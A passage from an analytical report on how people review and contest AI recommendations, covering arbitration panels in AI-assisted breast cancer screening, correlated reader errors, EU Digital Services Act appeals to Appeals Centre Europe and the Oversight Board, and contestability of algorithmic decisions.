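After arbitration, the AI arm was as good as the human arm, within the five-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance. This is useful for a country with 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. But the AI had seemed to offer more than a replacement for a scarce reader, because before arbitration the human and AI together flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two humans did. The panels dismissed most of these flags.

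In the AI arm, about 117 women with cancer were not recalled after arbitration, compared with about 56 in the human arm. The AI had correctly recommended recall for 93 of the 117. Of those 93 cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

Leaving out the panel can be misleading. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), simulated the same replacement without real panels, using data on 115,973 women from five screening services. It estimated that cancer detection would rise by 17.7%. In Warren and colleagues' data, the gain was almost the same before arbitration (17%) but less than 3% afterwards.

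### Why the panels dismissed real cancers

The panels had a difficult task because 93% of the cases they saw were of healthy women. They looked at the current images and any earlier ones, then at the first reader's notes and the boxes that the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The AI gave no reasons, and the panels could not see the scores it had calculated for each box. In the human arm, the paperwork included the second reader's opinion and any sketch of the suspicious area.

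Many of the boxes were also in the wrong place. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 overruled cases:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

A panel that looks inside a misplaced box and finds healthy tissue has good reason to dismiss it, even though the woman has cancer elsewhere in the breast. Even where the AI had marked the cancer, extra boxes may have distracted the panel or made the AI look unreliable. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 wrong boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. An AI model other than Google's also misplaced marks in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers. It marked 16 of the cancers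 correctly and marked the wrong place in 11 cases.

Earlier images probably played a part too. They were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cases, but for only about half of all arbitrations in the AI arm. The panels said the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the overruled cases that had them. The AI did not analyse these images. Having information the AI lacks is usually a good reason to override its recommendation, but here it may have misled the panels, because an area that has not changed in three years looks harmless and a slow-growing cancer might look much the same over that time.

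The panels were also sceptical of the AI. They were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the overruled cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed both the AI's decision and the correct answer.

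Arbitrators can discard an AI's correct findings even when they haven't seen its output, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. They reconstructed a procedure in which an AI and one specialist read each photograph and a second specialist settled any disagreement. The human diagnoses came from three specialists who hadn't seen the AI's output or one another's answers.

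For age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, the AI alone detected 92.9% of cases. After arbitration, the detection rate ranged from 84.2% to 95.0%, depending on which two specialists took part. The lowest rate came from the pair who diagnosed the disease least often. They could not have been reacting against the AI, so they must have judged the eyes with missed disease to be healthy. Two of the paper's four authors work for the company that makes the AI, but this result does little to promote the product.

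### Were the panels wrong?

Warren and colleagues' panels overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (74%). They also overruled 80 of its roughly 105 correct recalls of women whose cancers appeared later (about 76%), so they were no more likely to uphold a correct recall of these women than a false alarm. The panels were much better at recognising cancers that the original screening had found, and overruled the AI on only 13 of those.

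If the panels had accepted every AI recall that they overruled, they would have recalled 93 more women with cancer and 2,307 more without it. About one in 26 of these extra recalls would have been of a woman with cancer, compared with one in five of the recalls the panels actually made, so it would be unfair to call them careless. Some of the 93 cancers may also have been impossible to confirm at the time, particularly where the AI had marked the wrong place. To accept more of the AI's correct findings, the panels would have needed a better way to tell them from its false alarms.

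Panels in a live trial were also more sceptical of AI flags than of human ones. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) covers 54,991 women. Two radiologists and an AI independently read each woman's mammograms, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion.

| Who flagged the case | Share of flagged women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
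|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25.0% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman when only a radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had, although the women recalled after an AI flag were far more likely to have cancer. This suggests the panels were too strict with the AI, too lenient with their colleagues, or both. But they may have recalled only the most obvious of the AI's findings and rightly rejected the rest, so these figures don't prove that they dismissed many cancers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to check the dismissed cases for interval cancers once enough time had passed.

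Panels sometimes act on a cancer that only the AI found. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a German study in which AI joined two human readers. The AI alone flagged 10 of the 115 cancers that the programme detected, and the consensus conference agreed to investigate all 10. However, the study counted a woman as cancer-free if the conference recommended no further tests, so it could not count any cancers that the AI flagged and the conference wrongly dismissed.

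Warren and colleagues suggest giving panels a confidence value for each box and the type of abnormality the AI has detected, and having the AI analyse earlier images as well. Readers could also learn how past cases turned out, so they know which kinds of box to take seriously. A service could send cases straight to the clinic when the AI is very confident. It could also offer some women earlier follow-up or an additional scan, so the panel would not have to choose between a full recall and another three years' wait.

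Alternatively, the system can first ask the original reader to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" used in Germany that prompts radiologists to review a mammogram they called normal when the AI rates it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these prompts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This can catch some missed cancers without a panel, but it leaves the decision with the radiologist who missed them.

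### How much work arbitration creates

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of ordinary human reads for the cases that the AI can process, but increases the number of arbitrations. The increase in Warren and colleagues' study depended heavily on the local rule:

| Centre | Arbitrations with two humans | Arbitrations with a human and AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 (disagreements only) | 891 (3.9% of cases) | 2,158 (9.4%) | 142% |
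| Centre 2 (every proposed recall) | 2,558 (11.3%) | 3,125 (13.8%) | 22% |

Centre 2 already arbitrated far more cases than centre 1, because its panel checked every proposed recall and its readers flagged more healthy women. The AI performed about equally at both centres, so it differed much more from the human readers at centre 1, who were more selective.

An arbitration takes longer than an ordinary read. Warren and colleagues assumed that it takes five times as long, and estimated that AI would cut total reading time by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. But applying that assumption to their published counts gives a cut of only about a third at each centre. Kelly and colleagues made the same assumption for their five services and calculated that reading time would fall by 32%, with 46% fewer screening reads and 60% more arbitration reads.

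These savings would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as 18 ordinary reads at centre 1, or 40 at centre 2. But the staff who save time may not be the ones who do the extra arbitration. In England, an arbitrator working alone must work at consultant level, and Kelly and colleagues note that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. A service could therefore save time overall and still overload its consultants.

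The retinal study found a larger reduction partly because it counted each arbitration as a single read. Baek and colleagues report that human reads fell from between 2.00 and 2.10 per photograph to between 1.02 and 1.11. Specialists disagreed with one another about retinal vein occlusion, a blockage of a vein in the eye, on only 0.2–0.3% of photographs, but the AI disagreed with them on 7.3%. If each arbitration took as long as five reads, the saving for that disease would fall from almost half to about a third, much as in breast screening.

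The panel's workload also depends on the AI's threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, simulated AI as the first reader in Denmark. The arbitration rate rose from 2.9% to 4.0% when they set the threshold to match the first readers' specificity, and to 5.1% when they matched sensitivity instead.

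A threshold that works on old images may not work on new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently at two services in 2023 and 2024, using thresholds based on images from about 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI's decisions had counted during the first weeks, the panels would have had many more cases to review. A tired or hurried panel might then have been even more inclined to dismiss the AI's flags.

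Adding AI as a third reader creates more arbitration and does not reduce the number of ordinary reads. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the number of cases at the consensus conference rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. The programme found ten more cancers, with about 86 extra conference cases and 15 extra recalls for each.

### Errors that never reach arbitration

The panel can't correct a missed cancer if both readers have called the mammogram normal. The number of these shared errors depends on how often each reader is wrong and how much their errors tend to overlap.

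Suppose two readers each answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong with probability *p*. If their errors are unrelated, the probability that both are wrong is *p* × *p*. If they find the same cases difficult, the probability is higher:

**P(both wrong) = p² + φp(1 − p)**

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when one reader's error reveals nothing about whether the other is wrong, and 1 when they are always wrong together. The probability that exactly one of them is wrong, which produces a disagreement, is 2 × (*p* − P(both wrong)). If each is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, the results are:

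| Correlation of errors (φ) | Both wrong, so no dispute | One wrong, so disputed | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 855 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

If the two readers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero, the panel has half as many disputes to settle, but even a perfect panel would leave 55 errors uncorrected instead of 10. A manager who saw only the number of disputes might think the readers had improved, although each is still wrong in 100 cases.

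Under the rule that sends every proposed recall to arbitration, the panel also sees the false alarms that both readers raise, but it still sees none of the cancers that both miss.

Danish data suggest that 0.5 is a realistic correlation between the cancers a human reader misses and those an AI misses. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim et al., 2023) compared an AI with the first human reader on 249,402 screenings, which included 2,033 cancers. The first reader found 63.5% of the cancers, the AI found 63.6%, and they disagreed on 23%. Both must therefore have missed about 25% of the cancers, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. This gives a correlation of about 0.5. Some of the cancers both missed were interval cancers that may not have been visible on the mammogram to any reader.

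A human and an AI can share fewer errors than two humans do. In Warren and colleagues' study, both readers missed about 320 of the 723 cancers when both were human, and about 250 when one was the AI. With the AI, at least one reader recommended recall for about 70 more women with cancer, but after arbitration the difference was only about nine.

When choosing a second reader, an institution should consider how different its errors are from the first reader's as well as how accurate it is. Two readers who are each wrong in 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, are both wrong in about 26 cases per 1,000, compared with 10 per 1,000 for two readers who are each wrong in 10% of cases but err independently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models tend to make similar errors, which is a reason to be wary of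 using a second AI as the second reader.

Overlap also affects how much weight a panel should give to agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses "correlation neglect", the mistake of treating two overlapping opinions as independent evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows in a related model that a person who makes this mistake can become less accurate when she gets a more capable AI, because she counts the same evidence twice.

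The Swedish panels may have made a similar mistake with their human colleagues. When two radiologists flagged a case and the AI did not, the panels recalled 57% of the women, but only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. When the AI and one radiologist flagged a case, the panels recalled 39% of the women, and 25% of those recalled had cancer. Two radiologists may well be misled by the same harmless feature, and the absence of an AI flag was some evidence that the feature was harmless.

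Arbitration does not show how many cancers both readers missed. A service finds out about them only when the women develop symptoms or return for their next screening, unless it also audits a sample of the cases on which the readers agreed.

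## Appeals after the decision: evidence from content moderation

When Facebook removes a post, the user usually finds out quickly and may well appeal, whereas a woman whose cancer both readers missed doesn't know to ask for another look. But the post stays down until somebody reverses the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users appeal to the platform and to an outside body, and requires platforms to report how often they reverse their own decisions.

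### One removed photograph

Facebook removed a picture by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes, although blurring covered both nipples, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. In December 2025 the photographer took the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body in Dublin, which describes the case in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026. The DSA, in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2022), gives such a user three steps short of a court case:

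| Step | What happens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | The platform explains what it restricted, which rule or law it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to object | Platforms owe no statement for deceptive high-volume commercial content |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | For at least six months after the decision, the user can complain free of charge and must get a reasoned answer | The reviewers answer to the platform |
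| Out-of-court settlement (Article 21) | A certified outside body of the user's choice gives its own decision, normally within 90 days | The platform does not have to comply |

A user can go to an outside body while her complaint to the platform is pending, or without complaining to the platform at all (Husovec, 2024, *Fair Moderation Process*). Both options are also open to people who report a post that the platform leaves up, so the procedure covers missed violations as well as wrongful removals.

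Article 20 bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions. It does not obviously stop a platform from having a model draft the answer and a staff member approve it. A reviewer who mostly approves drafts could be as prone to automation bias as anyone else who sees an AI's output before forming a view.

A user who wants to argue that a model misread her post also needs to know that a model was involved. The statement of reasons should include this, but platforms' records of automation are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that eight platforms sent to the EU's public database in the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summary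 reports, yet marked none of these statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as not automated, although it had acted almost instantly.

Appeals Centre Europe sided with the photographer and recommended that Meta restore the picture for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026. The photographer won under Meta's own rules, which an outside body has to apply alongside the law. If Meta had banned every nude photograph, the photographer would probably have lost.

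### How many appeals succeed

Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversals don't include wrong decisions that nobody appealed. Outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

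Appeals Centre Europe alone received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About half were eligible, and it decided 10,285 of them, in 65 days on average. The results depended heavily on the type of dispute:

| What the user disputed | Decisions | Decisions in which the Centre saw the content | Overturned, where it saw the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
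| Refusal to remove content | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Roughly 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 10,285 | 2,907 | 59% |

In the other 7,378 cases, 72% of the total, the platform did not send the content and the Centre decided for the user without seeing it. If these cases are counted as reversals, platforms lost 88% of all cases. Only the 59% figure is based on a judgement of whether the platform had followed its rules.

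### When the platform sends no evidence

The Centre calls these rulings default decisions. It first checks that a dispute is eligible, then asks the platform for the content. For a suspended account, it asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user. If the disputed post is still online, the Centre can review it through the user's link, which helps explain why default decisions are much less common in these disputes.

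Without such a rule, a platform could block an appeal by never sending the file. The rule puts the burden on the platform, which holds the evidence. But a default decision doesn't establish that the platform made an error, so the platform can't learn from it what to fix. It may also favour a user whose account the platform was right to suspend. In the suspension cases where the Centre did see the content, it agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time. The platforms may have sent an unusual selection of cases, so the proportion may be different for the rest.

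Platforms give several reasons for not sending content. In some suspension cases, they told the Centre they could not locate the post, although the user had supplied the details the platforms had agreed were enough to find it. In others, they sent only the user's profile text, or argued that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21. YouTube had sent nothing by August 2025, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes (Dawn, *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*). YouTube replied that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data (The Sun Malaysia, *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*). The two later agreed terms for sharing data, and YouTube sent its first files, which suggests the privacy objection was at least partly a practical problem they could solve.

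Winning by default may get the user nothing, because outside bodies cannot bind the platform. The Centre reports that frustrated users message it every week. The decisions it makes after a review often have little effect too. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three organisations that monitor hate speech, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. It also found that a TikTok video broke the platform's policy on AI-generated content by using AI to make a newsreader appear to say something they had not said, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026.

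Husovec describes outside decisions as "systemically but not individually binding". A platform may reject any single decision, but he argues that a platform that ignores them routinely and without justification is not engaging in good faith, as Article 21 requires. He acknowledges that other lawyers read the duty more narrowly, as requiring platforms to take part in the procedure but not to accept its results. On either reading, a platform that routinely withholds the evidence hardly seems to be taking part. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* summarised an external study for the Commission, which lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas.

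### Choosing the reviewer

An institution that receives an appeal can send it to four kinds of reviewer:

| Reviewer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The team that made the decision | It knows the case and can answer quickly | It has to find fault with its own work |
| A separate team in the same organisation | It has no decision of its own to defend and can see all the records | It answers to the same management |
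| An outside body | The organisation's management has no authority over it | It may see only the evidence it is sent, and may be unable to enforce its decision |
| Another automated system | It can recheck every appeal within seconds | It may repeat the first system's error, and under the DSA it cannot decide a complaint alone |

A separate team is more independent if its managers have no commercial reason to prefer one answer. Husovec cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who proposes separating the staff who enforce moderation rules from those whose success depends on growth or political lobbying. A hospital could similarly keep appeals about an AI system away from the managers who bought it.

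Independence also depends on who pays the reviewer. Husovec doubts that the Oversight Board, the review body that Meta created, could be certified under Article 21 in its present form, because Meta funds the organisation behind it and appointed some of its members. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* notes that Appeals Centre Europe obtained certification, although it started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. The grant alone doesn't show bias towards Meta, and the Appeals Centre's report criticises the company at length.

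The current fees may create the opposite problem. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that all eleven certified bodies are free for users and that platforms pay whether they win or lose. A body therefore earns more by attracting more disputes. Because users choose which body to approach and are unlikely to return to one that usually rejects their appeals, bodies could be tempted to favour them. The paper draws on the experience of an industry partnership's working group of platforms, which have an obvious interest in lower fees, but the incentive it identifies is real.

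### Why overturn rates do not rank reviewers

Outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed in early 2025, while platforms reversed their own decisions in 30% of internal appeals. Outside bodies may be better at finding errors, and platforms may be reluctant to admit them, but a difference in the cases each reviewed could also produce this gap on its own.

Suppose a reviewer judges 90% of cases correctly, whether the platform's original decision was right or wrong. If the platform was wrong in 20 of 100 appeals, the reviewer overturns 18 of those errors and 8 of the 80 correct decisions, which gives an overturn rate of 26%. If the platform was wrong in 60 of 100, the reviewer, still 90% accurate, overturns 54 errors and 4 correct decisions, which gives a rate of 58%.

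Cases that reach an outside body differ from internal appeals in several ways. The platform may already have corrected its most obvious mistakes. But users who find an outside body and fill in its form may have stronger cases than those who press a button in the app. Appeals Centre Europe also rejects whole categories of dispute, such as those over copyright and hacked accounts. Some complainants are specialists, such as the Slovak digital safety group digiQ, which won 84% of its disputes in which the Centre saw the content.

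The Centre's overall overturn rate depends heavily on the mix of cases it reviews. In about half the cases where it saw the content, the platform had left up a post reported as hate speech, and the Centre overturned 70% of those decisions. It overturned 31% of decisions on posts reported as misinformation. If the Centre had reviewed equal numbers of removals, refusals to remove and suspensions, and its overturn rate for each type had stayed the same, its overall rate would have been 50% instead of 59%.

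A later change in the mix of disputes probably helped raise the overturn rate. Between October 2025 and September 2026 the Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions it could review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Fraud and scams had become the largest group of eligible disputes. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases involving scam content that platforms had left online, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The overturn rate could therefore have risen a lot even if the Centre's standards stayed the same.

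In its first *Transparency Report* (2025), Appeals Centre Europe also says that it overturned more than three-quarters of decisions. But the Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that this total includes cases in which the platform sent no content, so the two reports' nearly identical figures measure different things.

Comparing platforms by overturn rate has the same problem. The Centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech and 58% of YouTube's. TikTok may have applied its rules less well, or the people disputing its decisions may have chosen clearer violations. A fair comparison of reviewers or platforms would require the same people to judge similar cases from each without knowing the earlier decision.

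### How one case can change a policy

Appeals Centre Europe rules on individual disputes and does not comment on general policy in its decisions. The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, also comments on policy. It selects a small number of users' appeals against Meta's decisions and issues a binding ruling on each. It then recommends changes to the rules, which Meta may reject (Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes both powers). A user who wins before the Board gets her post back, but other users benefit only if Meta also accepts the recommendation.

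According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board has made 317 recommendations since 2021, and 74% of them have been implemented, are in progress or cover work Meta says it already does. The last group involves no change, so the share that changed anything must be lower. One result of the recommendations was that Meta began to label content that AI had created or altered.

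A case about Iranian protest content from 2022 provides a rare measure of an appeal's wider effect. *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) reports that Instagram posts containing the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei") rose by 29% after the Board's decision. If the policy change caused the increase, one appeal protected many people who had never appealed. But events in Iran may also have made more people want to post the slogan, and it is impossible to distinguish between the two explanations from the count alone.

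The Board's method suits errors that come from a rule or from the way a model applies it, but it is a poor way to correct isolated mistakes because the Board hears so few cases. Appeals Centre Europe's caseload could serve a similar purpose if someone looked for patterns in it. Three of the organisations that brought disputes about hate speech have looked for such patterns, and the Centre passed their examples to EU regulators for a report on systemic risks.

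### Do appeals make decisions more accurate, or seem fairer?

In 2018 and 2019, before the DSA, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside appeals in a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. Participants playing the platform made more accurate decisions when outside appeals were available. Husovec's reasoning for the design is that platforms tend to remove too much, and if each mistake costs them a little money, they have a reason to improve their internal process.

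The experiment supports a different system from the one the EU now has. In the game, the outside decision was binding, and the person appealing paid a fee large enough to matter. The platform refunded the fee and paid the reviewer only if the appeal succeeded. The final law made the decisions non-binding and limited the user's fee to a nominal amount. According to Sullivan and colleagues, competition then eliminated the fee. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of five euros but never charged it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about ten euros in March 2026.

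A platform that pays for appeals whether it wins or loses spends as much defending a correct decision as a wrong one. It can still save money by making decisions that fewer people dispute, but it no longer pays extra when it is wrong. Restoring the fee for users would deter some who have good cases, and the Hungarian authorities said they abolished theirs to remove a barrier. An institution could keep appeals free and charge the cost of each successful one to the department that made the wrong decision.

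Offering an appeal may do little to make decisions seem fairer. In an online experiment published in 2020, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios found that none of the appeal designs they tested made participants see automated moderation decisions as fairer than they did with no appeal. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, to automated moderation and to its inconsistency. An appeal that only reconsiders one post does not address the last two complaints. Messages from users who won by default at Appeals Centre Europe also suggest that people care whether their account comes back, not just whether somebody agreed with them.

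### What this means for disputes raised by staff

A content moderator who thinks an automated label is wrong cannot use Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA, because these give rights to users of the service and people who report posts. Her employer has to give her a way to dispute the label. It could borrow from the DSA, for example by telling her which rule the label is based on and having a person answer her objection.

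The default decision may be the most useful part to borrow. If a caseworker at a welfare agency disputes a fraud flag, the agency could give the team that runs the system five working days to produce the records behind the flag, and drop the flag if the team doesn't. Unlike Appeals Centre Europe, the agency can make this binding, because it controls both the caseworker and the team. The rule works only where wrongly dropping a recommendation is safer than wrongly following it. A hospital shouldn't cancel a sepsis alert because the supplier is slow to answer, and no ward could wait 65 days for a ruling.

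The success rate of users' appeals is almost no guide to how often staff are right when they dispute an AI system's recommendation, because users have more at stake in each decision and may never have read the policy. Appeals are also judged by a different standard. An appeal reviewer checks whether the platform followed its own rules, whereas a later blood test can show that a nurse who disputed an alert was right about the patient, even if the alert worked as designed.

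Users' appeals are also an uneven check on how moderators use labels. A user can appeal if a moderator follows a wrong label and removes a harmless post, but a user whose harmful post stays up because a moderator set aside a correct label has no reason to complain, so that mistake comes to light only if somebody else reports the post. A platform could reduce this imbalance by having a second moderator check a sample of the labels that staff set aside. When a moderator removes a post but records that she doubts the label, the platform could also send the case for review without waiting for the user to appeal.

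## Notice, grounds and evidence for a dispute

A caseworker can't dispute a fraud flag if she doesn't know that a model produced it, and she will struggle to dispute one that comes without a reason. Research on contestability describes what people need to challenge a decision that affects them, and staff need much the same things.

Researchers and institutions don't agree on what contestability is. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics principles, one of which was that people should have an efficient way to challenge an algorithm's use or output. The companies, universities, public bodies and individuals who wrote the submissions broadly saw contestability as a way to protect individuals and thought it required the same processes as challenging a human decision, but they disagreed about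 its nature.

Academic definitions of contestability also differ. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) quote a broad definition by Alfrink and colleagues, in which contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by ensuring that a human can intervene. Huang and Grote prefer to define it more narrowly, as giving a person information that she can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The broad definition also covers whether an institution should be using the model at all. The narrow one suits a dispute over a single recommendation better, although the information is of little use unless the challenger has someone to take it to.

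### What a challenger needs

| Requirement | What the institution provides | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that a model contributed to the decision | The challenger doesn't know there is anything to dispute |
| A reason she can answer | The main facts and the rule behind the output, in terms she understands | She can say only that she disagrees |
| Permitted grounds | A list of acceptable objections, with room for others | A reviewer can dismiss a sound objection as irrelevant |
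| Access to records | The input data, the output and the model version used at the time | She can't find out where the error arose |
| A reviewer with power | Someone who may change the result and, if necessary, the rule | She wins the argument but the result stands |

Institutions often fail to give people the notice and grounds they need to dispute a decision. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that US states using algorithms had failed to tell people about decisions, explained them inadequately or given too little information about how to appeal.

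Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, want agencies to give notice twice. An agency should tell the public before it adopts a system, so that critics can find faults before the system affects many people, and should later tell each person whose case the system helps to decide. They also want agencies to be able to reproduce any disputed decision, which means keeping old versions of the model and its settings. This could be difficult for a hospital whose supplier updates a language model without keeping the old one available. The hospital would have to secure access to old versions in its contract. Landau and colleagues also want contracts to stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge.

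### Four grounds for a dispute

A challenger's ground is the kind of error she alleges. It determines what evidence she needs and what the reviewer should do if she is right.

| Ground | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income | Correct the data and run the model again |
| Relevant facts the model never saw | Software flags a student's essay as cheating, but she has handwritten notes and dated drafts | Have a person weigh the new facts |
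| A case outside what the model was built for | A model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder | Set the output aside for this patient |
| A wrong rule or objective | A model ranks patients by their expected health costs, although the hospital wants to know who most needs care | Change the objective and reconsider the other patients |

Aisha and Yaojun are hypothetical examples from Huang and Grote. Aisha's problem is the easiest to prevent, because the bank could ask applicants to check their records before it decides.

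Yaojun's objection takes more knowledge. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the model's pattern is reasonable for most vegans. People with thalassaemia tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. If the model is right about 95% of patients, he has to give a reason to think he is among the other 5%. His condition may also have been missing from the model's input, but adding it would not help if the model had learned nothing about patients like him.

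The fourth ground needs a reviewer with more authority than the other grounds do. The loan officer whose programme excludes applicants with a score of 580 could show that the rule is foolish, but a reviewer who may only check whether the score is correct would have to reject his objection. Landau and colleagues give the example of a benefit that the law grants for "medical necessity". The agency shouldn't presume that the factors in its model are the only way to show necessity, and a person with a right to contest the decision must be able to present other factors.

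### Opening a review and reversing a result

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. The triggering standard requires a challenger to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough for the institution to open a review. The overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. When Melissa Beebe said that the sepsis algorithm had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account, she gave a good reason for a review. The negative blood test was much stronger evidence that the alert was wrong.

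An institution that requires proof of an error before it opens a review can make its dispute procedure almost useless, because the proof is often in records that the challenger will see only if a review begins. Suppose staff at a welfare agency dispute 100 fraud flags, of which 20 are wrong. They can prove four of the errors from their own files, but the proof of the other 16 is in the system's records, so those 16 would go unreviewed.

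| Rule | Reviews opened | Errors corrected | Errors left | Share of reviews that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff must prove the error first | 4 | 4 | 16 | 100% |
| Staff must give a specific reason for doubt (as they do in all 100 cases) | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |

The stricter rule looks better in the agency's statistics, since every review succeeds. The looser rule requires 80 reviews of correct flags, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what a review costs. If reviewers always reach the right answer once they have the records, opening a review is worthwhile when

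**chance that the recommendation is wrong > cost of a review / cost of an uncorrected error**

If a wrong fraud flag does 20 times as much harm as carrying out a review, the agency should open a review whenever the chance of error is above 5%. The agency needs far more evidence to drop the flag without further investigation. If wrongly dropping a flag is as bad as wrongly keeping one, the chance of error should be above 50%. A 20% chance of error therefore justifies checking the records but not dropping the flag.

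The burden of proof can also change during a dispute. According to Huang and Grote, the person challenging a decision has to find the error in her own case, while developers and institutions have to show that the model is reliable in general. An institution could misuse this division by answering every objection with the model's overall accuracy. Once a caseworker has given a specific reason for doubt, the team that runs the system should have to show that the flag was sound in that case, because the team has the records.

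### Why an explanation is not enough

Many researchers expect software that explains a model's output to help people challenge it. One common kind is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as an income $5,000 higher. Applicants can understand this easily, and the bank can generate it without revealing how the model works. (A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is a different thing, and may change as soon as the user objects.)

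Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that such explanations don't justify reversing a decision. They begin with what would make a decision correct by the institution's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but can't know in advance who will. It therefore accepts some risk and approves an applicant if

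**p(x) > τ**

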